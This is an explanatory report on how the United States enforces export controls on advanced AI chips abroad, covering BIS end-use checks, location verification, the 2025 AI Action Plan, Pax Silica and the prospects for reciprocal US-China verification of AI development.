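# US enforcement of AI chip export controls and the prospect of reciprocal verification

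## Export controls and reciprocal verification: the basic difference

The United States restricts exports of the advanced computer chips used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), and it checks what happens to those chips abroad. US officials can visit a foreign buyer, ask for its records and refuse further sales. No foreign government has a matching right to check computing inside the United States. This is unilateral enforcement, in which one state designs the checks and imposes them under its own law without submitting to them itself. In reciprocal verification, which is familiar from arms control, each party to an agreement accepts checks on its own territory so that the other can see whether it complies. The United States and China have no such agreement on AI.

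Chips are the point of control because they are the most tangible thing that AI depends on. A leading AI model also takes data, skilled people and good algorithms, but people can carry ideas across borders, and a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy. With narrow exceptions, published software and technology fall outside US export control. A chip has a serial number and can be in only one place at a time, and large models need a great many chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper largely by researchers at RAND, sets the scale worth overseeing at thousands of chips running for several months, which excludes smaller users.

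The current controls date from October 2022. US officials have since widened them intermittently to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for the most capable models, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### How a US rule follows a chip abroad

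The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). For AI chips, the rules depend largely on total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, performs just under 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Multiplying by the number of bits makes chips that handle numbers of different lengths comparable, since a chip can usually work twice as fast with numbers half as long.

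A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction, and BIS can attach conditions to it. The January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip sales to China, for example, requires the company that receives the chips to screen its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips over a network. A buyer in China therefore takes on a duty to a US agency as a condition of the sale.

The duty can also continue after the sale. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, all US-origin items remain subject to the regulations wherever they are. Sending a chip from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and giving it a new user or use within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. Either may need its own licence, even if every company involved is foreign.

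The foreign direct product rule extends this to goods that have never been in the United States. A chip made abroad falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Most leading AI chips are made in Taiwan, so without this rule much of the trade would fall outside US controls. For advanced computing chips, the rule applies to any destination, and a chip remains covered after it is built into a foreign-made server (National Law Review, 2026).

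Two lists single out particular recipients. The Entity List covers parties that BIS describes as "reasonably believed to be involved" in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, or at significant risk of becoming involved. Anyone sending them the items specified in their entries needs a licence. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. It has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to a TechCrunch count cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

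US export controls still apply to chips after they leave the country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes the official shorthand for this, "the law follows the goods". BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign reseller by its own decision, while a criminal case needs an indictment and usually an extradition. In practice, US reach is more limited than the law suggests. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does only if they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips, although they must ask about warning signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out. Avellar and Grunewald add that following a chip through a foreign company's books may be impractical unless that company's government cooperates. US law also requires BIS officers abroad to respect the host country's laws as far as possible.

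### Where the chips are, who uses them, and what for

The basic tool of the system is the end-use check. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, defines it as a visit to a company involved in an export to find out whether that company can be trusted with American goods. BIS makes these checks before it grants a licence (a pre-licence check) or after the goods arrive (a post-shipment verification). According to an older report by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), officials gather information about the export, then US personnel visit the foreign user and make a recommendation about that user. These visits are one part of end-use monitoring, the wider practice of following exported goods after sale. In an audit concerning goods bound for Russia and Belarus, not AI chips, the Commerce Department OIG (2026) found weaknesses in how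 BIS picks high-risk shipments to check, records the results and completes enforcement.

Avellar and Grunewald distinguish between an exported chip's end location, end user and end use. All three are worth verifying, and they call for different methods.

Location verification means any method of confirming where a chip is. An inspector can read serial numbers in the server room, or do so remotely by directing a staff member with a camera. Engineers can measure how long a chip takes to reply to a computer at a known location. Avellar and Grunewald also propose a cruder method, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner who had already sent them to another country would struggle to meet the deadline.

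Checking the user mostly means using paperwork to establish who owns the buyer, who owns that owner, and whether any of them appears on a US list. It works best before the sale and reveals little about what happens afterwards. Remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, makes checking even harder. A rack of chips in Malaysia can pass every location check while a company in Beijing does all the computing on it. Until late 2026 the EAR did not regulate remote access directly, although BIS could restrict it through licence conditions. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments.

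Use is the hardest of the three to establish. An auditor can compare a customer's stated purpose with its known business, but a front company with a plausible business defeats that. An auditor can also add up how much computing a provider has supplied to each customer:

Compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A customer running 750 H100s for 30 days at 40 per cent of their peak would perform about 8 × 10²³ operations. That figure would show whether the customer had exceeded a cap, but not whether it had trained a weapons model or a translation tool. Avellar and Grunewald also concede that some of the most worrying uses may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

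The paper rates ten methods. Three of them (on-site inspection, random returns and timed signals) are rated "high" for effectiveness, and all three concern the chips' location. No method that checks who uses the chips, or for what, is rated above "medium". These ratings are judgements, not test results, but they suggest that export enforcement is strongest at checking location, which matters least to an agreement about what states do with AI.

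### Verification between states

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules. Baker and colleagues reason that a state may refuse to limit its AI development if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. Each side accepts inspection in exchange for inspection of the other, which is a different motive from that of export control.

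Such a system would start with each state declaring its large computing facilities and what they do. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, verification would then have two parts. The first is to confirm that the declared work is what the state claims, for instance that a given model came from the reported training run and that its safety test results are genuine. The second is to confirm that the state has left nothing out, such as spare capacity at a known site or an unreported data centre. This is a much wider task than tracking exports. Export checks trace where chips covered by US law went, while verifying an agreement would require accounting for all of a country's large-scale computing, including chips it designed and made itself.

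*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by private researchers, illustrates the duties reciprocal verification could involve, though it is one of the stricter proposals. Parties would accept continuous on-site verification of total chip use at declared clusters, much as states admit International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors to declared nuclear sites. A common technical body would coordinate the rerunning of declared computing jobs to check the declarations. If the body could not be sufficiently sure that a set of chips was not doing prohibited work, the owners would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Sensitive sites could admit foreign inspectors less often and rely more on automated monitoring.

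In a mutual system, each side also has to decide whose equipment to trust, a problem the US government hardly faces when it checks exports. A monitoring function inside an Nvidia chip may satisfy American officials, but Chinese officials would have to consider that the American company that built it might have built in something else. Baker and colleagues count "untrusted suppliers" among the severe security challenges for on-chip verification, and they suggest using separate devices that both sides have examined, such as taps on the cables between chips. Those devices would have to show that a state had kept the rules without revealing its models, data or code. Much of this technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. Scher and Thiergart are less concerned about that because they think physical inspection can often replace the missing tools, if governments are willing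 to allow it.

### One data centre under both arrangements

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre with 3,000 H100s. At first it serves local customers. A year later it rents 1,000 of the chips to a subsidiary of a Chinese firm.

The November 2026 rule requires a licence to give companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. The subsidiary has 1,000 H100s, or 16 million TPP. The Malaysian operator therefore needs BIS's authorisation, because the use of the chips has changed even though they have not moved. Its suppliers must keep records of how it checks who owns its customers. If it will not provide enough information, they must resolve that before shipping anything more. The operator stays in business with American suppliers, but the Chinese government learns nothing from the process about computing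 in the United States.

Suppose instead that Malaysia, China and the United States have all joined an agreement on large-scale AI training. Malaysia declares the site and its 3,000 chips to a common body. Inspectors acceptable to all the parties count the chips, compare power use with the declared work, and have a sample of jobs rerun. The test is whether a job breaks a rule that all three states accepted, and the customer's nationality may not matter. Data centres in Texas and Inner Mongolia undergo the same inspection.

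### The point in dispute and six questions

Export controls normally rely on one-way checks, in which a state that sells sensitive goods checks its buyers without offering them inspections in return. The dispute is over whether these checks help or hinder reciprocal verification.

Avellar and Grunewald think export enforcement could help by providing a narrow setting in which to test methods that a broader agreement might later need. They present this as an opportunity, not a finding. They have already borrowed in the other direction, taking several of their ideas for export enforcement from nuclear inspection. Baker and colleagues also see a possible bargain. If the United States could verify how buyers use its chips, it might replace bans on whole countries with narrower limits and sell more chips.

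The opposite argument is about incentives. A country subject to these checks as part of an effort to hold it back has reason to distrust the tools and to build its own chips, which US inspectors will never see. If the United States can already inspect others without opening its own data centres, it has less reason to open them. Both arguments are plausible, and which one fits depends on how particular checks work. Six questions make the cases comparable.

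1. Who undergoes the check? Export law puts duties on companies. An agreement puts them on states, which must then answer for the companies on their soil.
2. Who carries it out? It could be a BIS officer, the exporter, a private auditor or an inspector whom both sides have accepted.
3. Who holds the data? US agencies keep export filings to themselves. A mutual system has to share enough to convince a rival and still protect trade and military secrets.
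4. On what legal basis does the check rest? The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises US officials to conduct end-use checks abroad. A treaty rests on the consent of each party.
5. What does the checked party receive? It may be chips, a faster licence, evidence about its rival's conduct, or only the avoidance of a penalty.
6. Do the checks cover computing in the United States? Under Part 734, shipping a chip from one US state to another is not an export, so 1,000 H100s in Texas would not need the licence that the Malaysian operator needs. The EAR do apply at home in some ways: releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export, and certain rules bind Americans wherever they are. Other US laws may reach domestic data centres too, so the export rules alone cannot settle the answer.

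## What the 2025 AI Action Plan asks for

The White House set out the Trump administration's AI policy in *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, credits the plan to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office; David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. The 23-page plan has three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Enforcement of chip controls comes under the third, which contains about 16 of the plan's more than 100 recommended actions, according to the law firm Davis Polk's briefing *America's AI Action Plan Pillar 3* (2025).

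The plan is not law. Baker McKenzie's *What the New White House AI Action Plan and Executive Order Mean* notes that it does not bind anyone and that agencies have to act for it to take effect. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an annotated copy of the text, classes it as applying mainly to the government, not to companies.

### Two recommendations on enforcement

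Two of the 16 actions concern tracking chips after sale. Under one, the Commerce Department would work with the White House science office, the National Security Council and industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced AI chips, to ensure that the chips "are not in countries of concern".

The plan calls for exploring chip features but does not require them, though some readers interpreted it more strongly. *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes Commerce's task as identifying features "to impose" on chips. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, noticed that the plan only says "explore" and found the caution understandable. It suggested that exploration could already include a trial with Nvidia on chips in high-risk countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would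 go further than the plan.

The condition depends only on whether a chip is in a country of concern, not on who uses it or why. Chips in Malaysia and Texas both satisfy it. The recommendation is not limited to exported chips, so a feature that Nvidia built into its whole range would also be present in American data centres. It would have nothing to detect there, and the check would have consequences only for chips in countries of concern.

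The other recommendation relies more on people than on hardware. Commerce would start a joint effort with intelligence officials on chip enforcement worldwide. They would follow developments in AI computing to make sure they covered every country through which chips might be smuggled. Commerce could then use what they learned to expand end-use monitoring in high-risk countries, especially those where BIS has no Export Control Officer (an official posted abroad whose work includes end-use checks). Using intelligence this way would help a small agency choose where to send inspectors, but it would be awkward in a mutual system, since governments are reluctant to share intelligence even with allies.

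### The terms for allies

Alongside these checks, the AI Action Plan proposes exporting the full American AI "stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance". Groups of companies would propose packages to the Commerce Department. The State Department and several trade and finance agencies would help arrange deals that meet US-approved security requirements.

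The plan does not define the alliance or the requirements. Crowell & Moring expected the requirements to resemble those in the deals Trump had promoted on his Middle East trip that spring. Whatever the requirements are, the US government would approve them and the buyer would have to meet them. An ally that joined on these terms would get chips but would have no say over the security of data centres in the United States.

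The plan would also put pressure on allies. An American ban achieves little if a Japanese or Dutch company sells China the same product, a practice the plan calls "backfill". The administration would first encourage allies to copy US controls. If they backfilled instead, it would use the foreign direct product rule or secondary tariffs, which are duties on a country's goods because of its dealings with someone else. For example, if a Japanese firm sold China a chipmaking machine part that American firms were barred from selling there, Washington could claim authority over the part because US technology went into making it, or it could tax Japanese goods that had nothing to do with chips. The plan also recommends new controls on such parts. The United States and its allies already restrict the main machines, but not many of the components inside them.

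For cooperation on controls, the plan favours "plurilateral" agreements among willing countries while "avoiding the sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies", though its wording leaves those bodies a role. Under a plurilateral control, a group of suppliers agrees on restrictions to apply to a country outside the group. China would therefore have no part in writing the control and would gain no rights under it.

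The section on international forums is more hostile in tone. It says that too many efforts by bodies such as the United Nations, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have let Chinese companies shape standards for surveillance. It calls for American diplomats to argue vigorously in these forums for rules that favour innovation and reflect American values. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States took part in one large multilateral dialogue on AI in 2026 only at the working level, through a senior adviser from the White House science office.

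### What the plan recommends for American computing

At home, the administration wants agencies to exempt much data-centre construction from environmental review, speed up permits and offer federal land for building. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would test the most capable models for risks such as aiding cyberattacks or the development of biological or nuclear weapons. It would do this "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The plan does not give CAISI the power to test a model if its developer refuses, or give foreign governments a role in the testing.

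Some recommendations place conditions on American computing. Data centres should not contain technology from foreign adversaries. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would help write security standards for data centres that handle secret work. The Defense Department would also negotiate priority access to commercial computing for national emergencies. All of these measures protect or serve the United States. Nothing in the three pillars gives an ally, a rival or an international body the right to find out where American chips are or how American data centres are used.

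The AI Action Plan recommends requiring every institution with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This shows that the officials had no general objection to compulsory checks at home, though they did not propose similar ones for large data centres.

The plan neither proposes nor rules out an agreement with China on verifying AI development. It opposes burdensome regulation, certain codes of conduct, and dependence on treaty bodies alone. A system of inspections might well have counted as burdensome regulation, and the plan's premise of a race for "global dominance" also leaves little reason to propose letting Chinese inspectors into the United States. Even so, the administration has since been willing to discuss AI safety with Beijing. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported in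 November 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two governments to work out ways of warning each other about safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems. The plan did not anticipate these steps, though they do not amount to verification.

### From guidance to Pax Silica

Part of the enforcement policy predated the plan by ten weeks. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's system of worldwide limits on chip exports. At the same time, it issued three guidance documents and promised a replacement rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*.

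In its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters that advanced chips could support military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. It listed warning signs in a customer's behaviour and steps to take before selling, which left most of the checking to the seller.

A separate policy statement covered how the chips are used. A foreign company that trains an AI model for a customer headquartered in China may be added to the Entity List if the model could support such weapons or military intelligence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes that this can happen even if nobody has violated an export rule. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares the threat to a "secondary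 sanction" because it covers dealings that US export law does not otherwise reach. In this respect, the May guidance went further than the plan's location recommendation, which concerns only where the chips are. The remaining document covered Huawei's AI chips.

Trump gave the offer to allies legal form in July 2025 by signing Executive Order 14320, which created the American AI Exports Program. Officials also had to look for foreign regulations and technical barriers that might hold back American products, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Plan Seeks to Boost Exports, Strengthen Export Controls*. Progress since then has been mostly administrative. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit up to 27 August 2026, found that Commerce had received 78 applications but had not publicly named a winning package. It also found no public financing commitment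 for one.

The alliance began to take shape in December 2025 as Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed its founding declaration with representatives of Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. The text, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), contains both parts of the plan's bargain. Participants will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full stack. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each government to keep and enforce its own rules.

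Officials and analysts have described the initiative's purpose differently. According to VOA, the State Department said at the launch that it did not mean to isolate any country. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes it as an attempt to build a coalition that can compete with China. Helberg is closer to the second description in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*, where he speaks of winning a race against opponents who use other countries' dependence on them "as a leash".

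Pax Silica grew quickly. The European Union joined on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The group then had 24 countries, plus the EU and Taiwan, by Bean's count in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. At the same summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the statement commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The plan had wanted American diplomats to argue for something close to this in the UN and the G20, but the administration obtained it in a forum of its own. Bean reports that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object to its leaving out Canada and Mexico. He still thinks it is the best-placed grouping of its kind.

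On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI since that September. The signatories plan to work together against theft and smuggling of AI technology. CSET had described the 2025 plan as casting a wide net, and the five working groups proposed in the declaration are similarly broad, though none is on mutual inspection of data centres. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists their subjects as policy that favours innovation, adoption of AI, supply chains, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and security and resilience.

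The list of signatories is also short. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar signed. Taiwan, which makes most leading AI chips, did not sign, and the Netherlands didn't either, although The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) had listed it among Pax Silica's members in June. China's foreign ministry responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA.

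### What the administration has carried out

Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. After thirteen months, the Wilson Center reviewed all 103 recommendations. It judged that the government had partly implemented 54, completed an administrative step for seven, and was still working on nine. It could not verify the other 33 from public evidence.

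Under the plan's third pillar, the export programme has been set up but has no deals yet. Pax Silica gives the alliance members and a set of principles but no binding controls. CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI Governance Tracker Roundup 3* found no visible results from the proposed controls on parts for chipmaking machines at the time of its review. The Wilson Center found that the administration had not yet made major revisions to the Biden-era controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, although BIS had already issued its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, which could be considered a major revision.

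Progress on the two enforcement recommendations is harder to judge. In its discussion of the third pillar, the Wilson Center reports no result for location verification or wider end-use monitoring. Joint work with intelligence officials could go on for years without becoming public, so the lack of evidence is only a weak sign that it hasn't started. The November 2026 rule on remote access, which came after the audit, substantially changes chip controls but deals with a problem that neither recommendation covers.

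### The reasoning behind the plan and its critics

The argument for the plan starts with the importance of advanced computing to both economic growth and new military capabilities. The United States and its close allies hold near-monopolies over many steps in making the chips, so for now they can largely decide who gets them. Even imperfect denial is useful, because a rival trains fewer large models if smuggled chips arrive late and cost more. The AI Action Plan also expects the dangers of today's American models to be a preview of what adversaries will have later, so a lead would give the government time to find those dangers and prepare for them.

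Selling to allies is part of the same strategy. If Washington restricted everyone, buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers, and the United States would lose revenue and influence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on security policy, notes that the Diffusion Rule had already provoked a backlash from allies and describes the new approach as a shift from restriction towards promotion. Better enforcement makes that shift safer, because a government that can trace chips after sale can allow more customers with less risk. On this view, verification need not be reciprocal, because allies accept conditions in return for chips and China has no claim to inspect a supplier that is trying to stay ahead of it. Inspections of American data centres might also reveal how the United States maintains its lead.

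The case is coherent, but another part of the plan weakens it. The administration also wants American companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best American chips can run an American model on the chips it has. The controls would still have some value, because training a new model of the same quality takes a great deal of computing, but they would have more if the models were restricted too.

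A location report is useful only if someone acts on it, and IAPS warned that BIS would lack the resources to do so unless Congress approved the president's request for more funding. Expanding inspections where BIS has no resident officer would add to its workload. The Wilson Center found progress weakest where a recommendation depended on construction, funding from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments, and concluded that executive action alone could not achieve much of this work. The threat of secondary tariffs makes agreement with foreign governments harder to get, because Washington needs help tracing missing servers from some of the same governments it might penalise for backfilling.

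The commercial objection is lost sales. PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* describes the export offer as an admission that strict controls could push countries towards adversaries' technology, and it cites a $4.5 billion inventory charge that Nvidia took because of chip trade policy. The charge shows what restricting sales can cost a company, but it is weaker evidence against checking chips that a customer has already bought. If monitoring put buyers off, they would order from Huawei instead, and Nvidia's inventory charge can't be used to estimate how many orders would be lost that way.

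## On-site inspections of foreign buyers, including in China

End-use checks, which the AI Action Plan proposed expanding, are much older than the controls on AI chips. In fiscal year 2004, US officials completed about 600 visits to foreign users of American goods, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), from the US government news service USINFO. In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 54 were pre-licence checks and 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, so nearly all concerned goods that had already shipped. The totals cover all items BIS controls, not only AI chips.

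### From shipping record to visit

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure in detail. It examined checks on goods at risk of reaching Russia and Belarus. A check begins when a specialist searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for a suspicious shipment, buyer or destination. BIS issues targeting priorities every year, but most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know about them or did not use them. One specialist reviewed the past 12 months of transactions, while another went back five years. They searched millions of records largely by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

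Choosing cases by suspicion is a sensible use of a small staff, but the results don't measure how common diversion is. Of 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 38 found signs of a violation and 94 were inconclusive. Those shares would probably be lower among exports in general, but they could be too low for the goods that matter most if the specialists suspected the wrong shipments.

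The next step is to get the host government's consent. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer who will make the visit arranges a date with the US embassy and the host government. A host government that objects can leave the request unanswered or keep postponing the date without openly refusing. Even a cooperative one learns in advance who will be visited, which makes surprise inspections difficult.

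Before the visit, the specialist tries to obtain the export licence and its conditions, the shipping papers, the invoice and a product description. The officer then goes to the site to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as declared. Export Control Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates made about 88 per cent of the checks in fiscal year 2025. Other US personnel make the rest. In a review of firearms exports, GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS had given no guidance to the trade-promotion staff who did some of this work.

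For AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company send its inventory, serial numbers and a map of its server racks before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors would then read the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and compare them with the inventory and with the numbers reported to BIS. But BIS often has no suitable record for this comparison. Its licence and export files show how many chips a buyer has received over time, which may differ from how many should be in the building today, and the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require an inventory log. Data centres that BIS has approved as validated end users must keep one, and they report to BIS twice a year.

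After the visit, the officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor in BIS makes the final decision. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, and BIS takes no further action. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, such as a missing item or a forbidden use. The specialist must then open a lead for investigators and put the company on an internal watch list, so that BIS examines its future licence applications more closely. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company had vanished or refused entry. The company also goes on the watch list and may be added to the public Unverified List.

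BIS did not always file records of its checks or act promptly on the results. In 111 of the 157 cases that the auditors reviewed, the case system lacked supporting records, and in seven of these the staff could not find any documents, including the officer's trip report. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks produced no investigative lead. BIS added one company to the watch list 706 days after closing the check on it.

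When an investigation does follow, BIS generally takes four to five years to finish it. The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, his testimony as BIS's head of enforcement, Peters (2026) asked Congress to consider raising that maximum. For a buyer of AI chips, losing future supplies may matter more than a fine imposed years later.

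### Officers and money

BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad in mid-2026 and wanted 65, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony by the under secretary who runs the agency (Kessler, 2026). If 25 officials made 88 per cent of the 2025 checks, each would have averaged about 65 checks that year, besides their other duties. At the same pace, 65 officials could make about 4,200 a year.

The extra posts are part of a request for $450 million and 1,077 positions across BIS in fiscal year 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The enforcement unit's funding, which was $87 million in fiscal year 2025, would rise from $122 million to $301 million, and its positions from 299 to 669. Kessler told Congress that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

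Congress has been willing to spend more, though not always as much as the administration wanted. The president requested $303 million for BIS for fiscal year 2026, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Congress provided $235 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, whose summary of the 2027 House bill shows the full $450 million. A larger budget would also test the agency's ability to plan. BIS grew from 403 funded positions to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and GAO found it had no long-term plan for the workforce it needed.

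Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would be short of resources even with $450 million. They would reserve physical inspections for high-risk exports and let accredited private auditors do some of the work, although no accreditation system exists yet. Their concern is reasonable for exports as a whole, but large AI systems are easier to inspect because data centres hold thousands of their chips. One visit can cover goods worth more than hundreds of ordinary shipments. Forty more officers could help considerably with these inspections if BIS knew which sites to visit.

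### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector at a large data centre does not need to read every serial number. Suppose that 1 per cent of the chips in a large stock have gone. A serial number picked at random from the inventory then has a 99 per cent chance of belonging to a chip that is still there. If the inspector picks n numbers, the chance that every one of those chips is present is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, the inspector needs:

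1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The inspector must therefore check 299 chips. This number is practically the same for a stock of 100,000 or a million. It falls slightly for a small stock, because each chip the inspector finds raises the share of missing chips among those left to check. If 30 of a site's 3,000 chips are missing, 284 checks are enough.

The number of checks an inspector needs depends far more on the share of chips missing than on the size of the stock. If a tenth are missing, 29 checks are enough, but if one in a thousand is missing, the inspector needs 2,995. Sampling therefore detects large-scale diversion well but can easily miss small amounts. It also shows only that chips are missing, and the inspector would have to keep counting to learn how many.

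The calculation assumes that the inspector draws the sample from a complete list of the chips that should be present, because a sample taken from the racks could not reveal missing chips. The inspector, not the host, must choose the sample at random and must recognise every absence. If the inspector recognised only half of the absences, the number of checks needed would double to 598. Hosts may also deceive inspectors, as Avellar and Grunewald note that a 2026 indictment over servers sent to China alleges the defendants did.

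A further assumption is that the inspector can sample chips from the whole national stock. If one of 100 equally sized data centres has sold all its chips to smugglers, one per cent of the stock is missing, but an inspector who visits a single site at random has only a 1 in 100 chance of choosing that one. Reading 299 serial numbers at any other site would not reveal the loss. Location checks by signal could help the inspector find the right site.

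### The 2004 understanding with China

For years China frustrated American attempts to check whether computers and other goods sold for civilian use had gone to its military. On 21 April 2004 the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed on procedures for end-use visits and for consulting each other about problems. They announced the understanding at a meeting of a joint trade commission, and the official American summary, *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), says it resolved a "long-standing issue".

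The inducement to allow the visits was trade, and the summary presents them as a way to increase American sales of high-technology goods to China, with safeguards. Kenneth Juster, who then ran BIS, said more generally that October that countries could expect more flexible licensing if they allowed checks, but not if they obstructed them. According to USINFO, he said that American teams were now making their visits on schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions so far. BIS had an officer in Beijing and had added one in Hong Kong that year.

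China does not appear to have received a matching right. The American summary describes visits to check on US exports but mentions no visits by Chinese officials to companies in the United States. It does not record whether Chinese negotiators asked for any, though a list of American achievements would be unlikely to include such a request. The benefit it describes for China is the prospect of more high-technology imports.

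The understanding left the Chinese ministry with considerable control because BIS needed its cooperation to schedule a visit. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, said the ministry routinely "constrained" the checks while she was in government and sometimes allowed only half a day for one (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). If half a day means four hours, an inspector reading 299 serial numbers would have about 48 seconds for each. The ministry could limit a visit through its date and length even if no Chinese officials accompanied the inspectors. The American summary does not specify whether they would.

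### Sixty days, and then sixty more

On 7 October 2022, the day it introduced the first controls on advanced AI chips, BIS set deadlines for these visits. If a government's failure to cooperate prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If this continues for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes the two periods.

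The Unverified List is the milder penalty. A company on it can still buy American goods, but its suppliers can no longer use licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain controlled goods without an individual licence. For goods that need no licence, the supplier must first get a signed statement from the company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) made the threat credible by changing the criteria for the Entity List. The change allowed BIS to list a company if its host government persistently refused to permit checks, even if the company had done nothing wrong. BIS acknowledged that the risk might arise from circumstances outside the company's control, but reasoned that it could not prevent diversion by a buyer it was unable to check. The policy also gives a Chinese company that depends on American equipment a strong reason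 to press its government to allow a visit.

Removing a company from the Entity List can be harder than adding it, because a committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. A company whose government allows an inspection only after the second deadline could therefore stay on the list if a single department objects to its removal.

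BIS immediately applied the policy by adding 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The second period began at once for these organisations and ended on 6 December 2022.

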